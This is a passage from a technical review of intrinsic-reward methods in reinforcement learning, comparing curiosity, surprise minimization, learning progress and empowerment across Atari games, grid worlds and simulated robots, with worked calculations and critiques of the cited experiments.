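| Total for n = 1 to 10,000 | 2,502 | 2.45 | 0.25 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error can collect about 2,500 units of reward by watching the lamp 10,000 times. If it were rewarded for learning progress instead, it could expect at most 0.25 units in total, however long it watched.

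Randomness is only one source of error that further exploration won't fix. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues write that error can also persist because the model lacks the necessary information or capacity, or because training fails to find the best fit. RND avoids the problems of randomness and missing information because its target is a fixed function of the picture. In the disagreement paper, Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary mechanics, but their movements are so hard to predict that an agent rewarded for prediction errors could keep playing with them and ignore every other object.

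### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

The large-scale study by Burda and colleagues is still the broadest record of what prediction-error curiosity does by itself. It covers 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated physics tasks and two three-dimensional mazes. In the main experiments, the agents received neither the game score nor a signal that an episode had ended. The team used the score only to evaluate the agents afterwards.

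Curious agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used ICM's features, and in 70% when they used features from a fixed random network. Random play is a weak baseline, and in games such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could score below it. In some other games, their scores came close to those of agents trained on the score itself. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

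Burda and colleagues suspect that game design partly explains the agents' scores. Designers arrange a game so that progress brings new things to see, so an agent looking for new things will often make progress. This seems right, and it limits what we can infer from the scores about less carefully arranged environments.

Some of the reported skills are also loosely described. The team reports that a simulated four-legged robot developed walking-like behaviour, and offers a video as evidence. The "juggling" agent controlled one paddle with two balls in play and learned to hit a ball that came into its area, which the team measured by counting bounces.

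### When does curiosity keep an agent alive?

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can easily predict. The agents therefore learned to avoid dying.

Burda and colleagues had removed the end-of-episode signal to make this a fair test. Prediction error is never negative, so an agent that is rewarded for it until death has a reason to prolong the game, regardless of what it finds hard to predict. The team notes that a reward of one for every step alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout. Without the signal, death is just another transition, and the agent should avoid it only if what follows is predictable.

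Dying can also earn a curious agent reward, much as falling did for the ICM agent in Berseth and colleagues' cliff environment. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player searches a temple full of traps, the RND reward spiked several times when the agent lost a life. Curiosity favours survival when the agent loses more reward by returning to a familiar beginning than it gains from the novelty of dying.

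Reducing the penalty for dying can even improve exploration. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge without its score. Agents found more rooms when future curiosity rewards continued after a game over than when they stopped there. The paper's explanation is that a risky jump towards a secret room may be worthwhile if failure only means replaying the beginning, but not if it cuts off all future reward.

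Curiosity-driven agents also tend to prolong play in Pong. In the two-player version of the large-scale study, one network with separate outputs controlled both paddles, and its only reward was curiosity. Rallies grew longer until the emulator reached a limit, began cycling through background colours at random and stopped responding. The team measured only episode length, which doesn't show whether the two sides were cooperating. Against the game's built-in opponent, episodes also lengthened while the score levelled off, so the agent was keeping the ball in play more than trying to win.

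### A television with a remote control

Burda and colleagues did not notice agents getting stuck on randomness in these games, so they built a maze to test for it. The maze has nine rooms, and the agent starts at the opposite end from a goal worth a reward of +1. Agents trained only on the goal reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

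The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both ICM's features and random ones, although some runs still reached the goal consistently after long training. With 30 equally likely channels, even a perfect model's surprise would be log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits at every press, compared with zero in a familiar corridor.

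ICM's features can exclude the motion of leaves, which the agent doesn't affect, but they help little when the agent causes the noise by pressing a remote. Inferring from two frames whether the agent pressed it requires features that represent what is on the screen, so the random picture becomes part of the prediction again.

The problem soon appeared in an ordinary game too. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained for comparison with RND were rewarded for the game score and for errors in predicting the next frame. The game occasionally repeated an agent's previous action instead of the new one, a standard way of adding randomness. An agent near a doorway could not predict whether its next step would take it through, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Its final score averaged 400, compared with 8,152 for RND.

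### How well do the remedies work?

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested several of these rewards on a car in a valley, dividing its possible positions and speeds into 100 bins. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. Their own method rewards a form of learning progress. One network predicts the next observation, and another estimates what the prediction error would have been before the latest update. The reward is the log of the estimated old error minus the log of the new one. The table gives the average share of bins that agents visited over five runs.

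| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error with ICM's features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

Prediction error collapsed when noise was added, as the theory suggests. Disagreement also did worse. Noise should stop being rewarding in the long run, but the models first need enough data to agree. Learning progress lost least, but its lead over disagreement with noise was small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 14.6 points). Without noise, disagreement was clearly better than learning progress.

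It also makes sense that RND lost, since new random observations can keep registering as unfamiliar. Hou and colleagues found a clearer advantage for learning progress in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit. It covered more of the maze than any other method, both with a wall of flickering pixels and with random photographs that appeared whenever the agent stood idle.

### Locked doors, a maze wall and a survival game

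Curious agents use tools when they need them to reach something new. In Montezuma's Revenge, reaching new rooms requires picking up keys and opening doors. RND agents trained without the game score consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. However, once an interaction became repetitive, the agents had no incentive to repeat it, so their scores went up and down.

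They were also poor at saving resources. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last two doors stand one behind the other. To open both, the agent has to leave two easier-to-find doors locked. Even agents that received the game score as well as the RND reward rarely did so. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that require saving something for later.

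A newer method rewards an agent for visiting states whose futures are hard to predict. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) train one network to encode the present state and action and another to encode a later state. Training moves the two encodings closer together when they come from the same stretch of experience and further apart when they don't. The reward is the distance between the present encoding and the encoding of a state the agent later reached, so it is large when the model would not have matched the two.

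In a U-shaped maze, a simulated humanoid with this reward learned to jump over the wall, which none of the other exploration methods in the comparison discovered. Positions beyond the wall were rewarding because they were hard to predict from inside. The paper calls the jump an escape, but the reward had no term for getting out. The agent got past the wall without changing it.

Mohamed and colleagues counted how many different positions a cube reached when a curiosity-driven agent controlled a simulated robot arm. The total was about 135,000, compared with 35,000 for an older method that rewards the errors of a world model. This shows considerable influence over the cube, but not that the agent could put it where anyone wanted. The environment's usual task is to move the cube from one bin to a target in another, but here dropping it in a new place counted as much as placing it on the target.

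The evidence from open-ended games comes mainly from Craftax-Classic, the survival game in which Ji and colleagues tested empowerment. Without task reward, the new method unlocked more achievements than random play, ICM, RND or a bonus for novelty within each episode. Its agents observed health, hunger and nearby creatures as well as the inventory features that had steered Ji and colleagues' agents towards gathering materials. Progress under this broader reward is therefore, in one respect, stronger evidence.

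The achievements still come from a list that people wrote to describe good play. They show that an agent made or collected something, but not why, and the total doesn't show how long the agents lived. The reward in Craftax also depended mostly on the near future, because the method used a discount of 0.3, which puts 91% of the weight on the two nearest time steps. Any longer projects must have come from the reinforcement learning algorithm adding up many short-range rewards, or from luck.

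In a small example with branching paths, the method's agent preferred to wait at a fork from which it could reach several different places. This looks like empowerment, and the two rewards do overlap. But with perfect encodings, the new reward is

H(future | s, a) + E[log p(future)]

where p is how common each future state is in past experience. The left-hand term rises with any variety in what follows, whether the agent chooses it or chance does. Empowerment subtracts the part due to chance. In practice the learned encodings filter out some noise, since random pixels don't help to match a state with its future, and an agent in a 256-by-256 grid with a noisy region still visited every cell.

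### Disorder, near misses and watching

None of these agents is rewarded for order itself. A curious agent has a reason to tidy up only if doing so leads to something new, and making a mess often produces novelty faster. The Breakout agent broke up an even wall of bricks, and the ICM agent in Tetris piled up new patterns of blocks. A television with a remote lets the agent produce new disorder with every press, without limit.

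Curiosity can also lead agents to take risks repeatedly. RND agents that had already collected all the points they could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stood between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The paper's proposed explanation (under the heading "dancing with skulls") is that these situations are hard to reach, so they are rare in the agent's experience and still earn a bonus.

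A curious agent may do nothing but watch its environment if the environment is unpredictable enough on its own. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) trained agents in grid worlds where walls moved at random. Agents rewarded for information gain fixated on the walls, stayed near their starting area and seldom reached the goal. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that, in practice, information gain often fails to distinguish ignorance from randomness. Much of this result follows from the formula they used. Like Rhinehart and colleagues' infogain reward, it measures uncertainty about the current state, so every random move of a wall counts as information.

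A simpler agent in the same study was rewarded for uncertainty about the rules themselves. It explored its world more thoroughly than any of the others, but it kept trying to learn the random effects of slippery ice, and it often slid into lava.

Agents rewarded for novelty found an even easier source of reward. Novelty was measured by counting visits to the states of a world model that was still learning, and its representations of the same places kept changing. Familiar scenes therefore kept counting as new, so the agents collected reward while seeing fewer new observations than any of the others.

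## How does stabilizing trade off against exploring, and can one agent do both?

Agents that minimize surprise tend to settle where nothing happens, and many curious agents linger where something unpredictable always does. Hugessen and colleagues designed their two grid worlds, Maze and Butterflies, to bring out both failures. Their surprise minimizer catches the fluttering insects but stands still in the maze. They also trained a surprise maximizer, which has the same reward with the sign reversed:

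r(s) = −log p(s)

The surprise maximizer does the opposite in both worlds. It walks through the maze and finds the exit, because every new position is a state it has rarely been in during that episode. Among the butterflies, it learns to keep out of their way. It therefore also influences how disorderly its world is, by preserving the source of the disorder.

Adding the two rewards together doesn't help. If the agent gets α log p(s) for familiarity and −β log p(s) for novelty, the total is (α − β) log p(s), which is one of the original rewards with a different weight. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and concludes that the two objectives have to be kept apart. The exploration bonus that helped SMiRL reach the safe room in Haunted House didn't cancel out because it measured novelty over all of training, while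 SMiRL measures familiarity within one episode. Other designs separate the objectives by episode, by policy, by time within an episode, or by the kind of uncertainty each covers.

### Choosing a direction for each episode

Hugessen and colleagues let the agent choose between minimizing and maximizing at the start of every episode. The choice is made by a multi-armed bandit, a simple algorithm for picking repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown, named after slot machines. It picks the option with the highest value of

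average feedback + c √(log t / N)

where t is the number of choices so far, N is how often the bandit has picked that option and c is a constant. The right-hand term gives neglected options another chance. A single network learns both behaviours and receives the current choice as an input.

The bandit needs feedback that doesn't depend on the task score. Hugessen and colleagues use the relative change in state entropy compared with an agent that acts at random:

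f = | H(agent) − H(random) | / H(random)

A random agent doesn't respond to anything it sees, so they reason that an agent whose entropy is far from the random level, in either direction, must be controlling it. Suppose random play has an entropy of 40 bits, minimizing lowers it to 30, and maximizing raises it to 44. These are changes of 25% and 10%, so the bandit gets feedback of 0.25 for minimizing and 0.1 for maximizing, and will mostly choose minimizing.

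The agents trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds. In both sizes of maze, the adaptive agent settled on maximizing surprise and consistently found the exit. In Tetris it settled on minimizing surprise and survived to the step limit. It also chose minimizing on the large Butterflies grid, where it caught more than half of the insects. It received no task reward and was not told which kind of world it was in.

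### When the bandit chooses disorder

On the small Butterflies grid, the adaptive agent learned to avoid the butterflies. Random movement already catches most of them there, so catching the rest changes the entropy little. Suppose random play leaves 20 bits of entropy, minimizing leaves 16 and maximizing leaves 32. The feedback is then 0.2 for minimizing and 0.6 for maximizing, so the bandit selects maximizing and the agent leaves the butterflies uncaught.

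Hugessen and colleagues checked this by varying the number of butterflies on the large grid. With very few butterflies, the agent caught nearly all of them. At low and medium densities it alternated between the two objectives, and at high densities it avoided the butterflies. So an agent that removes disorder from a nearly empty world would leave it in place in a crowded one, even though there is more to remove. They report that the adaptive agent matched or beat a task-trained agent in all the purpose-built worlds, but this is hard to reconcile with the results on the small grid.

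This happens because the formula compares the agent with random behaviour. It measures how much the agent changes entropy, and treats raising and lowering it as equally good. That is closer to a measure of influence than to a preference for order, and what counts as influence depends on what would have happened anyway.

On the MinAtar games, the bandit reliably found the direction in which entropy could change more. In Freeway, the adaptive agent also scored about as well as one trained on the game score, and the result in Breakout was similar. But in the three games where task-trained and random agents have similar entropy, an expert player would get feedback close to zero, which the bandit would treat as a lack of control. Choosing the direction better can't fix this, because skilled play in these games neither raises nor lowers entropy much compared with random play.

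In the full Atari version of Freeway, the adaptive agent scored slightly higher than the pure maximizer but lower than the task-trained agent. Hugessen and colleagues take this as a hint that mixing the objectives can produce behaviour that neither produces alone. The evidence is weak because the difference is small and comes from only five seeds.

### Two policies in one body

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, assign the objectives to two policies that take turns moving the same agent. The Control policy gets the SMiRL reward, applied to observations. The Explore policy is rewarded for whatever surprise the Control policy then experiences:

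Control: r = log p(o)

Explore: r = −(total Control reward in the following turn)

Only the second half of each Control turn counts toward the Control policy's reward, so the policy can first go through a disruptive stretch without penalty if it ends somewhere calm. SMiRL agents had difficulty getting through such a stretch to reach a calm state.

The design is meant to solve the noisy television problem, and the argument for it rests on an identity. If every observation reveals which state the agent is in, then

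H(observations) = average H(observation | state) + H(states)

The first term on the right is noise, such as lights that flash at random. The second is how widely the agent moves around. An agent that maximizes the entropy of its observations visits each state in proportion to eʰ, where h is that state's noise in nats. With three dark rooms and one room whose lights carry 5 nats of noise, it would spend e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or 98%, of its time in the noisy room. An agent that minimizes this entropy would stay in one dark room.

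In the game between the policies, the Explore policy gains nothing from noise that the Control policy can escape. Control heads for a dark room wherever Explore leaves the agent, so Explore can create surprise only by making Control end up in different dark rooms. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the agent comes within T steps of every state, where T is the length of a turn. The proof assumes that a dark room is always reachable in exactly T steps. The guarantee also weakens as turns get longer. If the agent can cross the whole map in one turn, visiting a single room is enough to satisfy the theorem.

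In test worlds with four rooms, some dark and some full of flashing lights, the agents eventually visited every room and explored more rooms per episode than agents trained with RND or SMiRL. In another world, a door separated a noisy room from a dark one. Control had the first and third of three 32-step turns, and Explore had the second. Control first learned to go to the dark room. Explore then learned to take the agent back to the point in the noisy room farthest from the door, so that Control had no time to return before surprise was measured. Control then learned to lock the door during its first turn.

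A SMiRL agent can also learn to walk into the dark room, but nothing in that environment would take it out again, so it has no reason to guard against being removed. The adversary is a lasting threat to calm, so the agent restricts the adversary's movements. It is rewarded only for familiar observations, and constraining the adversary is a means of getting them.

A similar world had a switch that stopped the lights from changing colour. RND agents never learned to press it. SMiRL agents and the two-policy agents pressed it about equally often, but when the program wiped the record of observations after each round, the two-policy agents pressed it more than SMiRL agents did. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Control then had more incentive to reduce disorder immediately because it had no earlier states to return to.

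They also tested the method in Doom and four Atari games, scoring the agents on game rewards they had never trained on. It did better than the other methods in Doom and three of the Atari games. But the team ran six seeds for each method and environment and compared only the top three, to measure best-case performance. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a typical run would do, especially for adversarial training, which is often unstable.

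The exception was Freeway, where SMiRL scored best. Fickinger and colleagues explain that an agent keeps entropy low in this game by not being hit by cars. Hugessen and colleagues' surprise minimizer scored zero in the same game. The chicken can also avoid being hit by never leaving the kerb, so both results are consistent with minimizing surprise. The teams used different learning algorithms and processed the images differently, and such small choices may decide whether an agent learns to cross safely or stay on the kerb.

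### Half an episode each

Zhao and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which the agent maximizes surprise in the first half of each episode and minimizes it in the second. One network learns both behaviors, with a skill input like the one in Ji and colleagues' empowerment method. Skill values between 0 and 1 belong to the maximizing half, and values between −1 and 0 to the minimizing half.

They measure surprise by distance. After compressing each step into a list of numbers, the program finds the most similar steps in a sample of the agent's experience and computes

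r = ± log(1 + average distance to the nearest neighbours)

A step identical to its neighbours gives zero. A step at an average distance of 3 from its neighbours gives log 4, or 1.39 nats, as a reward in the maximizing half and a penalty in the other.

The main tests used a simulated two-legged robot, four-legged robot and robot arm. Agents trained for 2 million steps on the intrinsic reward, then for 100,000 steps on one of 12 tasks. With 12 seeds per task, the mixture scored 6% higher overall than CIC, the same method without the minimizing half. The mixture averaged 635 on the four-legged robot's walking task, compared with 460 for CIC, but the two scored about the same on the two-legged robot's running task (531 and 535). When Zhao and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the two-legged robot's actions, CIC's scores fell, while the mixture's hardly changed.

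The simulated robots' environments change only when the robots move. The minimizing half therefore has no external disorder to remove, so it can't contribute by controlling the environment in that sense. The minimizing skills did poorly when used alone without further training. On the four-legged robot's running task, they scored 45, compared with 370 for the maximizing skills. On the two-legged robot, devoting 60% of each episode to maximizing gave better results than an even split on three of the four tasks. Perhaps the minimizing half mainly gives the agent practice at slowing down and holding a posture, which helps when a task reward is introduced later.

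Two Doom scenarios with fireballs provide a better test of stabilizing. Zhao and colleagues compared the mixture with a pure minimizer in both, again after training on the task. The mixture scored 510 against 462 in DefendTheLine, and about 63,500 against 51,800 in TakeCover. Agents did better if they had spent part of their time seeking out disorder, even in a world that already had plenty of it. Because the scores come after task training, they show that the mixture prepared agents better for the task, not that it produced more order.

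A fixed schedule can't respond to what happens, so an agent would start minimizing at the halfway point even if it had just found a new room. Zhao and colleagues also tried switching whenever the network's value estimates for the other half became more uncertain. On the four-legged robot, this raised the walking score from 635 to 758 but lowered the standing score from 911 to 869, and the threshold for switching needed tuning for each robot.

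### Learn first, then avoid noise

PRIME, the method that Furutanpey and Dustdar propose, has no switch. It uses one formula for both objectives:

U = information gain − λ × (remaining randomness of the next state)

Information gain here is about the rules of the world. It equals the total expected surprise of the next state minus the part that no amount of learning can remove, so an equivalent form is

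U = total surprise − (1 + λ) × irreducible surprise

The example of the lamp with the loose contact shows how one formula can lead to both stabilizing and exploring. The table gives values in bits for λ = 0.5, the setting used in the experiments.

| Available action | Total surprise | Irreducible part | Information gain | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try an unknown switch that always turns the lamp either on or off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
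| Use a switch already known to hold the lamp on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the lamp flickering | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The agent first tries the unknown switch to learn what it does. Once it knows, it has no more information to gain from the switch, and it earns more reward by keeping the lamp steady than by letting it flicker. The agent therefore shifts from exploring to stabilizing under the same reward function.

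SMiRL penalizes rare states, whereas PRIME penalizes transitions with random outcomes. A lamp that strictly alternates between on and off adds no penalty once the agent has learned the pattern, and walking around a familiar maze is penalized no more than standing still. The formula therefore gives the agent no incentive to enter a dark room, but it also doesn't reward leaving one if there is nothing left to learn.

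Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME on their own 10-by-10 versions of Butterflies and Maze, with 15 seeds and the same settings in both. The Butterflies column shows the average over all of training, and the Maze column shows the best run of 20 episodes, averaged over seeds.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode (of 6) | Share of Maze episodes reaching the exit, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.29 | 0 |
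| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

SMiRL and disagreement each did badly in one of the worlds, as expected from the trade-off. PRIME did reasonably well in both, but so did RND, an ordinary novelty reward with no term for stability. RND caught slightly fewer butterflies than PRIME and was more reliable in the maze. In Butterflies, SMiRL caught 2.71 butterflies per episode, little more than the 2.45 caught by an agent that walks to the centre and stays there, so its score shows little hunting. SMiRL trained for 250,000 steps, a fortieth of what Hugessen and colleagues allowed.

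PRIME's success in Butterflies comes mostly from its novelty term. The program approximates information gain by counting how often the agent has taken each action in each position with a given number of butterflies still alive. When the agent catches one, that number changes, and up to 500 combinations of position and action become new again. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that this drives the behaviour. They defend leaving the butterflies' positions out of the count because the agent can't learn anything from random fluttering. But including the number alive makes each catch rewarding, much as counting the inventory made gathering materials rewarding in Ji and colleagues' version of Craftax.

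These tests were a weak test of the noise penalty. Caught butterflies don't come back, so the agent can remove every source of randomness before an episode ends. Furutanpey and Dustdar say that testing whether the agent actively avoids noise still requires a permanent distraction. They also left a direct comparison with the two switching methods for later. The formula therefore supports the shift from exploring to stabilizing well, but that shift has hardly been tested in a trained agent.

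In the last 20 episodes of maze training, PRIME agents reached the exit only 4% of the time, and agents trained on the other intrinsic rewards showed a similar collapse. The theory predicts this because, once an agent has fully explored a maze without randomness, every action gives the same reward and the agent has no incentive to keep going to the exit. Furutanpey and Dustdar recommend saving the agent when its performance peaks and training it with a task reward from that point.

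### The agent that never inspects the alarm

All these designs assume that the exploring part finds out what the agent needs to know. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a simple environment in which several standard rewards lead an agent to skip the most informative action.

A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. It also has a display that shows a digit in a colour that changes at random. An agent can choose the digit by pressing a button, and it already knows how the display works. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with the display. If it inspects the machine, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then goes dark for good. If it plays, the display stays on. The agent can hear the alarm either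 way.

Viteri and colleagues compare the choices by asking whether one agent's record could replace another's. An agent that inspected can reproduce everything the playing agent would have seen, because it hears the same alarm and can imitate the display by tossing coins. The playing agent can't reproduce the answer from the inspection, because the alarm could still ring later, however long it has been silent. Inspecting is therefore strictly better as exploration.

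The rewards rank the choices differently.

| Reward | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, 1/√(times seen, including now), over 100 steps | at most about 20 | about 30 |
| Surprise per display reading after the start (bits) | 0 | 1 |
| Empowerment when the display is about to change (bits) | 0 | 1 |
| Information about the alarm at the start (bits) | 1 | 0 |

The count bonus favours playing because the display keeps producing several kinds of observation, while nearly every observation after an inspection is the same. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest count bonus skips the inspection if the horizon is at least 64 steps. Prediction error favours playing because the colours are random. Empowerment favours it because the agent can choose the digit, so an empowerment maximizer would have to give up some control to learn.

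An agent that maximizes information gain chooses the inspection, but only if it discounts the future or has a fixed horizon. The prior in the example gives even odds that the alarm never rings, and each further delay is half as likely as the one before. The total uncertainty is 2 bits, and an agent that only listens will eventually resolve all of it. Without discounting or a fixed horizon, inspecting and listening therefore yield the same total information gain.

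Some related rewards can lead an agent to choose less information. Suppose an agent can learn either four unknown bits at once or three of them one at a time, and its reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities it assigns to the 16 possibilities. Learning all four at once gives a reward of 1.875. Learning three one at a time gives 1 per step, for a total of 3, so the agent chooses that option and leaves the fourth bit unknown.

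The criterion in this work is demanding because it is based on the worst possible world. After ten silent ticks, an agent with the prior above already puts the chance of a later alarm at 1 in 1,025, so on average it loses little by skipping the inspection. The loss matters if a late alarm would be very harmful, or if the agent must make a decision before the silence becomes informative. The results are exact calculations of which policy earns the most reward, not experiments with trained agents, which might inspect the machine by chance or fail to find the best policy.

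Viteri and colleagues do not analyse surprise minimization, but it is easy to work out what a surprise minimizer would choose. After an inspection, almost every observation is zero, so surprise falls towards zero. With the display on, the random colours produce at least 0.81 bits of surprise per step. A surprise minimizer with a long enough horizon would therefore inspect the machine, but only because this turns off the display. If inspection left the display on and playing turned it off, the same agent would never inspect the machine to find out about the alarm.

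### Adults, children and agents in the same game

People seem to manage both exploration and control without being told to. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) studied how they do this in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*. They had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, the survival game on which Craftax is based, for up to 20 minutes. The players learned what the buttons did but got no goal and saw no score. The team also trained agents on novelty, state entropy and the game's achievements, for a million steps each.

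For each player, Lidayan and colleagues calculated how varied the visited states were (entropy), how much new experience each step brought (information gain) and how much influence the player had shown over what happened next (empowerment). Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements. Information gain was not consistently related to achievements, perhaps because a player can raise it by trying every button everywhere, even where most do nothing.

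Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be the better guide early in exploration and control the better guide later. This resembles the order in PRIME, except that PRIME's later phase avoids randomness, while the later phase here builds up influence.

The results could have a more mundane explanation. The study sums empowerment over all the states a player visited, so it can grow just because the player has been to more places and tried more actions there. The description of a state also includes the inventory, so making a pickaxe both counts as an achievement and creates new states. Some of the correlation therefore comes from how the team defined the measures. The team also did not train an agent to seek variety first and control later, which would test the suggestion directly.

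Adults did better than the intrinsically motivated agents on every measure of exploration, and the agents needed more than 100 times as much experience to reach similar performance. Most of the children and about half of the adults had played Minecraft before, which must account for part of the gap. The agent rewarded for state entropy ended with lower entropy, as the study measured it, than the other trained agents. Its training used a different description of the state than the study's measure did, so a reward for variety doesn't guarantee variety in the things people care about.

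### When does exploring help an agent to stabilize?

An agent that doesn't know what state the world is in has to explore in order to stabilize it. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) derives this for agents that try to make their future observations match a preferred distribution. An agent that is unsure of its situation can't choose actions that produce the preferred observations, so it can improve its objective only by gathering information. In practice, Rhinehart and colleagues' agents had to find particles before they could stop them.

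Necessary doesn't mean worthwhile, though. Suppose disorder costs the agent d bits of surprise per step. A search for a remedy takes k steps, adds e bits to each of them, and succeeds with probability p. Over an episode of T steps, and ignoring changes in the agent's model, searching pays if

p · d · (T − k) > k · e

Suppose the search takes 10 steps, each adding 3 bits of surprise, and the remedy then saves 1 bit per step. If the search is certain to succeed, it lowers total surprise in any episode longer than 40 steps. If it has a 25% chance of success, the episode has to be longer than 130 steps for the search to lower total surprise on average. In an already calm world, the saving per step, d, is zero and no search can lower total surprise, which is why the surprise minimizer stands still in the maze.

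A surprise minimizer can learn p and d only by searching. Each design that combines stabilizing with exploring therefore uses an adversary, a schedule, a bandit or a novelty term, rather than the stabilizing reward, to drive this initial search. IC2 does this with its exploration policy.

Empowerment doesn't remove the need for such help. In Mantiuk and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent that learned a world model and was rewarded only for empowerment explored the corner room where it started but never got through the narrow passage to the rest of the grid. Agents with the other intrinsic rewards got through.

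The two aims conflict directly when learning has a permanent downside, as in the alarm environment, or when the exploring agent is rewarded for the disorder itself. The butterflies are the clearest example of the second conflict. Both agents need to learn where the butterflies are and how they move, so the same exploration would serve either agent at first. The stabilizing agent then uses that knowledge to catch the butterflies, while the exploring agent uses it to keep them flying.

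## Have these objectives been tested on robots?

Most of the robots in this research are simulated, including Berseth and colleagues' humanoid and the bodies that Ji and colleagues used in AntSoccer and BuilderBench. A simulation is easy to restart, and a fall in it breaks nothing. Physical robots appear mostly in work on curiosity and on skill discovery, which trains one agent to produce many distinguishable behaviours. In most of these cases, the researchers trained the policy in simulation and then copied it onto the robot. They usually also added rewards for safe movement.

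### Why does empowerment keep a pendulum upright?

A pendulum on a stiff rod can rest hanging down or standing upright. Gravity counteracts small pushes when the pendulum hangs but amplifies them when it is upright, so small differences in action there lead to very different futures. An empowerment maximizer therefore has a reason to prefer the upright position.

The effect is easy to calculate for small angles. If a pendulum starts at rest and receives a constant push u, measured as an angular acceleration, its angle after t seconds is

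upright: (u/ω²)(cosh ωt − 1)

hanging: (u/ω²)(1 − cos ωt)

where ω² is the acceleration of gravity divided by the length of the rod. With a one-metre rod, the same push moves the upright pendulum about 5.2 times as far in one second as the hanging one. If noise is small, this gives the agent log₂ 5.2, or about 2.4 bits, of extra influence. Over a tenth of a second the two angles differ by less than 2%, so the advantage comes from looking further ahead.

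An upright pendulum soon falls without correction, so the agent has to balance it to keep this influence. If the pendulum starts out hanging motionless, a surprise minimizer has no comparable reason to swing it up, because its state is already predictable.

### Balancing simulated bodies

*Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) estimates empowerment with the same kind of lower bound that Mohamed and Rezende used. It adds a differentiable model of the world, which lets the program calculate how a small change in an action would change the outcome. The researchers supplied the equations of motion for the pendulum, and the program learned the model for the other bodies from sensor readings.

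The trained policy reliably swung the pendulum up from rest and balanced it. This requires nearly full speed on the way up and low speed at the top, which would be hard to write into a reward by hand. A simulated two-legged robot also learned to balance, and Karl and colleagues trained it without the standard reward's hand-tuned penalties for falling and for tilting its head. A robot that has tripped can still move its legs but can hardly affect anything else, so its empowerment is low. The paper shows snapshots of the balancing but gives no success rate.

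Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, a different team from the one behind the mixture of surprises, replaced the lower bound with a direct calculation. They treat the result of an action sequence as

outcome = G(s) × actions + noise

where the matrix G(s) describes how strongly the actions affect the outcome from state s. For such a channel, empowerment has a known formula:

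E(s) = max ½ Σ log(1 + σᵢpᵢ), with Σ pᵢ ≤ P

Here σᵢ measures how strongly the i-th independent pattern of actions moves the outcome, and pᵢ is the share of a limited action power P that goes into it. The best allocation puts more power into the effective patterns and may leave weak ones unused. Real bodies don't follow such a simple equation, so LatentGCE first uses neural networks to compress observations and action sequences into a form in which the equation roughly holds. In Ji and colleagues' later tests, an agent using LatentGCE kicked the ball into a corner.

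LatentGCE and both earlier methods moved a ball to the centre of a simulated box, but only LatentGCE consistently stabilized the pendulum. The comparison may understate how well Karl and colleagues' method works, since it mapped empowerment for the pendulum fairly accurately and had balanced one in their own experiments. Over 10 seeds, LatentGCE's estimates settled sooner and varied less. It also learned to swing the pendulum up using pairs of 64-by-64-pixel images as input. On a cart with a pole, it got the pole about as close to upright as agents rewarded for a small angle did.

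The hardest body to control was the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An agent maximizing empowerment over a horizon of 64 steps kept the hopper standing through a 200-step episode, whereas it fell under a random policy. A random policy is a weak baseline for balancing, but the agent kept the hopper up without any reward for height or for staying upright.

These agents stabilized only their own bodies, and only in simulation. Karl and colleagues left physical systems to future work. In 2013, Salge and colleagues knew of very little use of empowerment on real robots beyond a proof of principle on an AIBO, Sony's robot dog.

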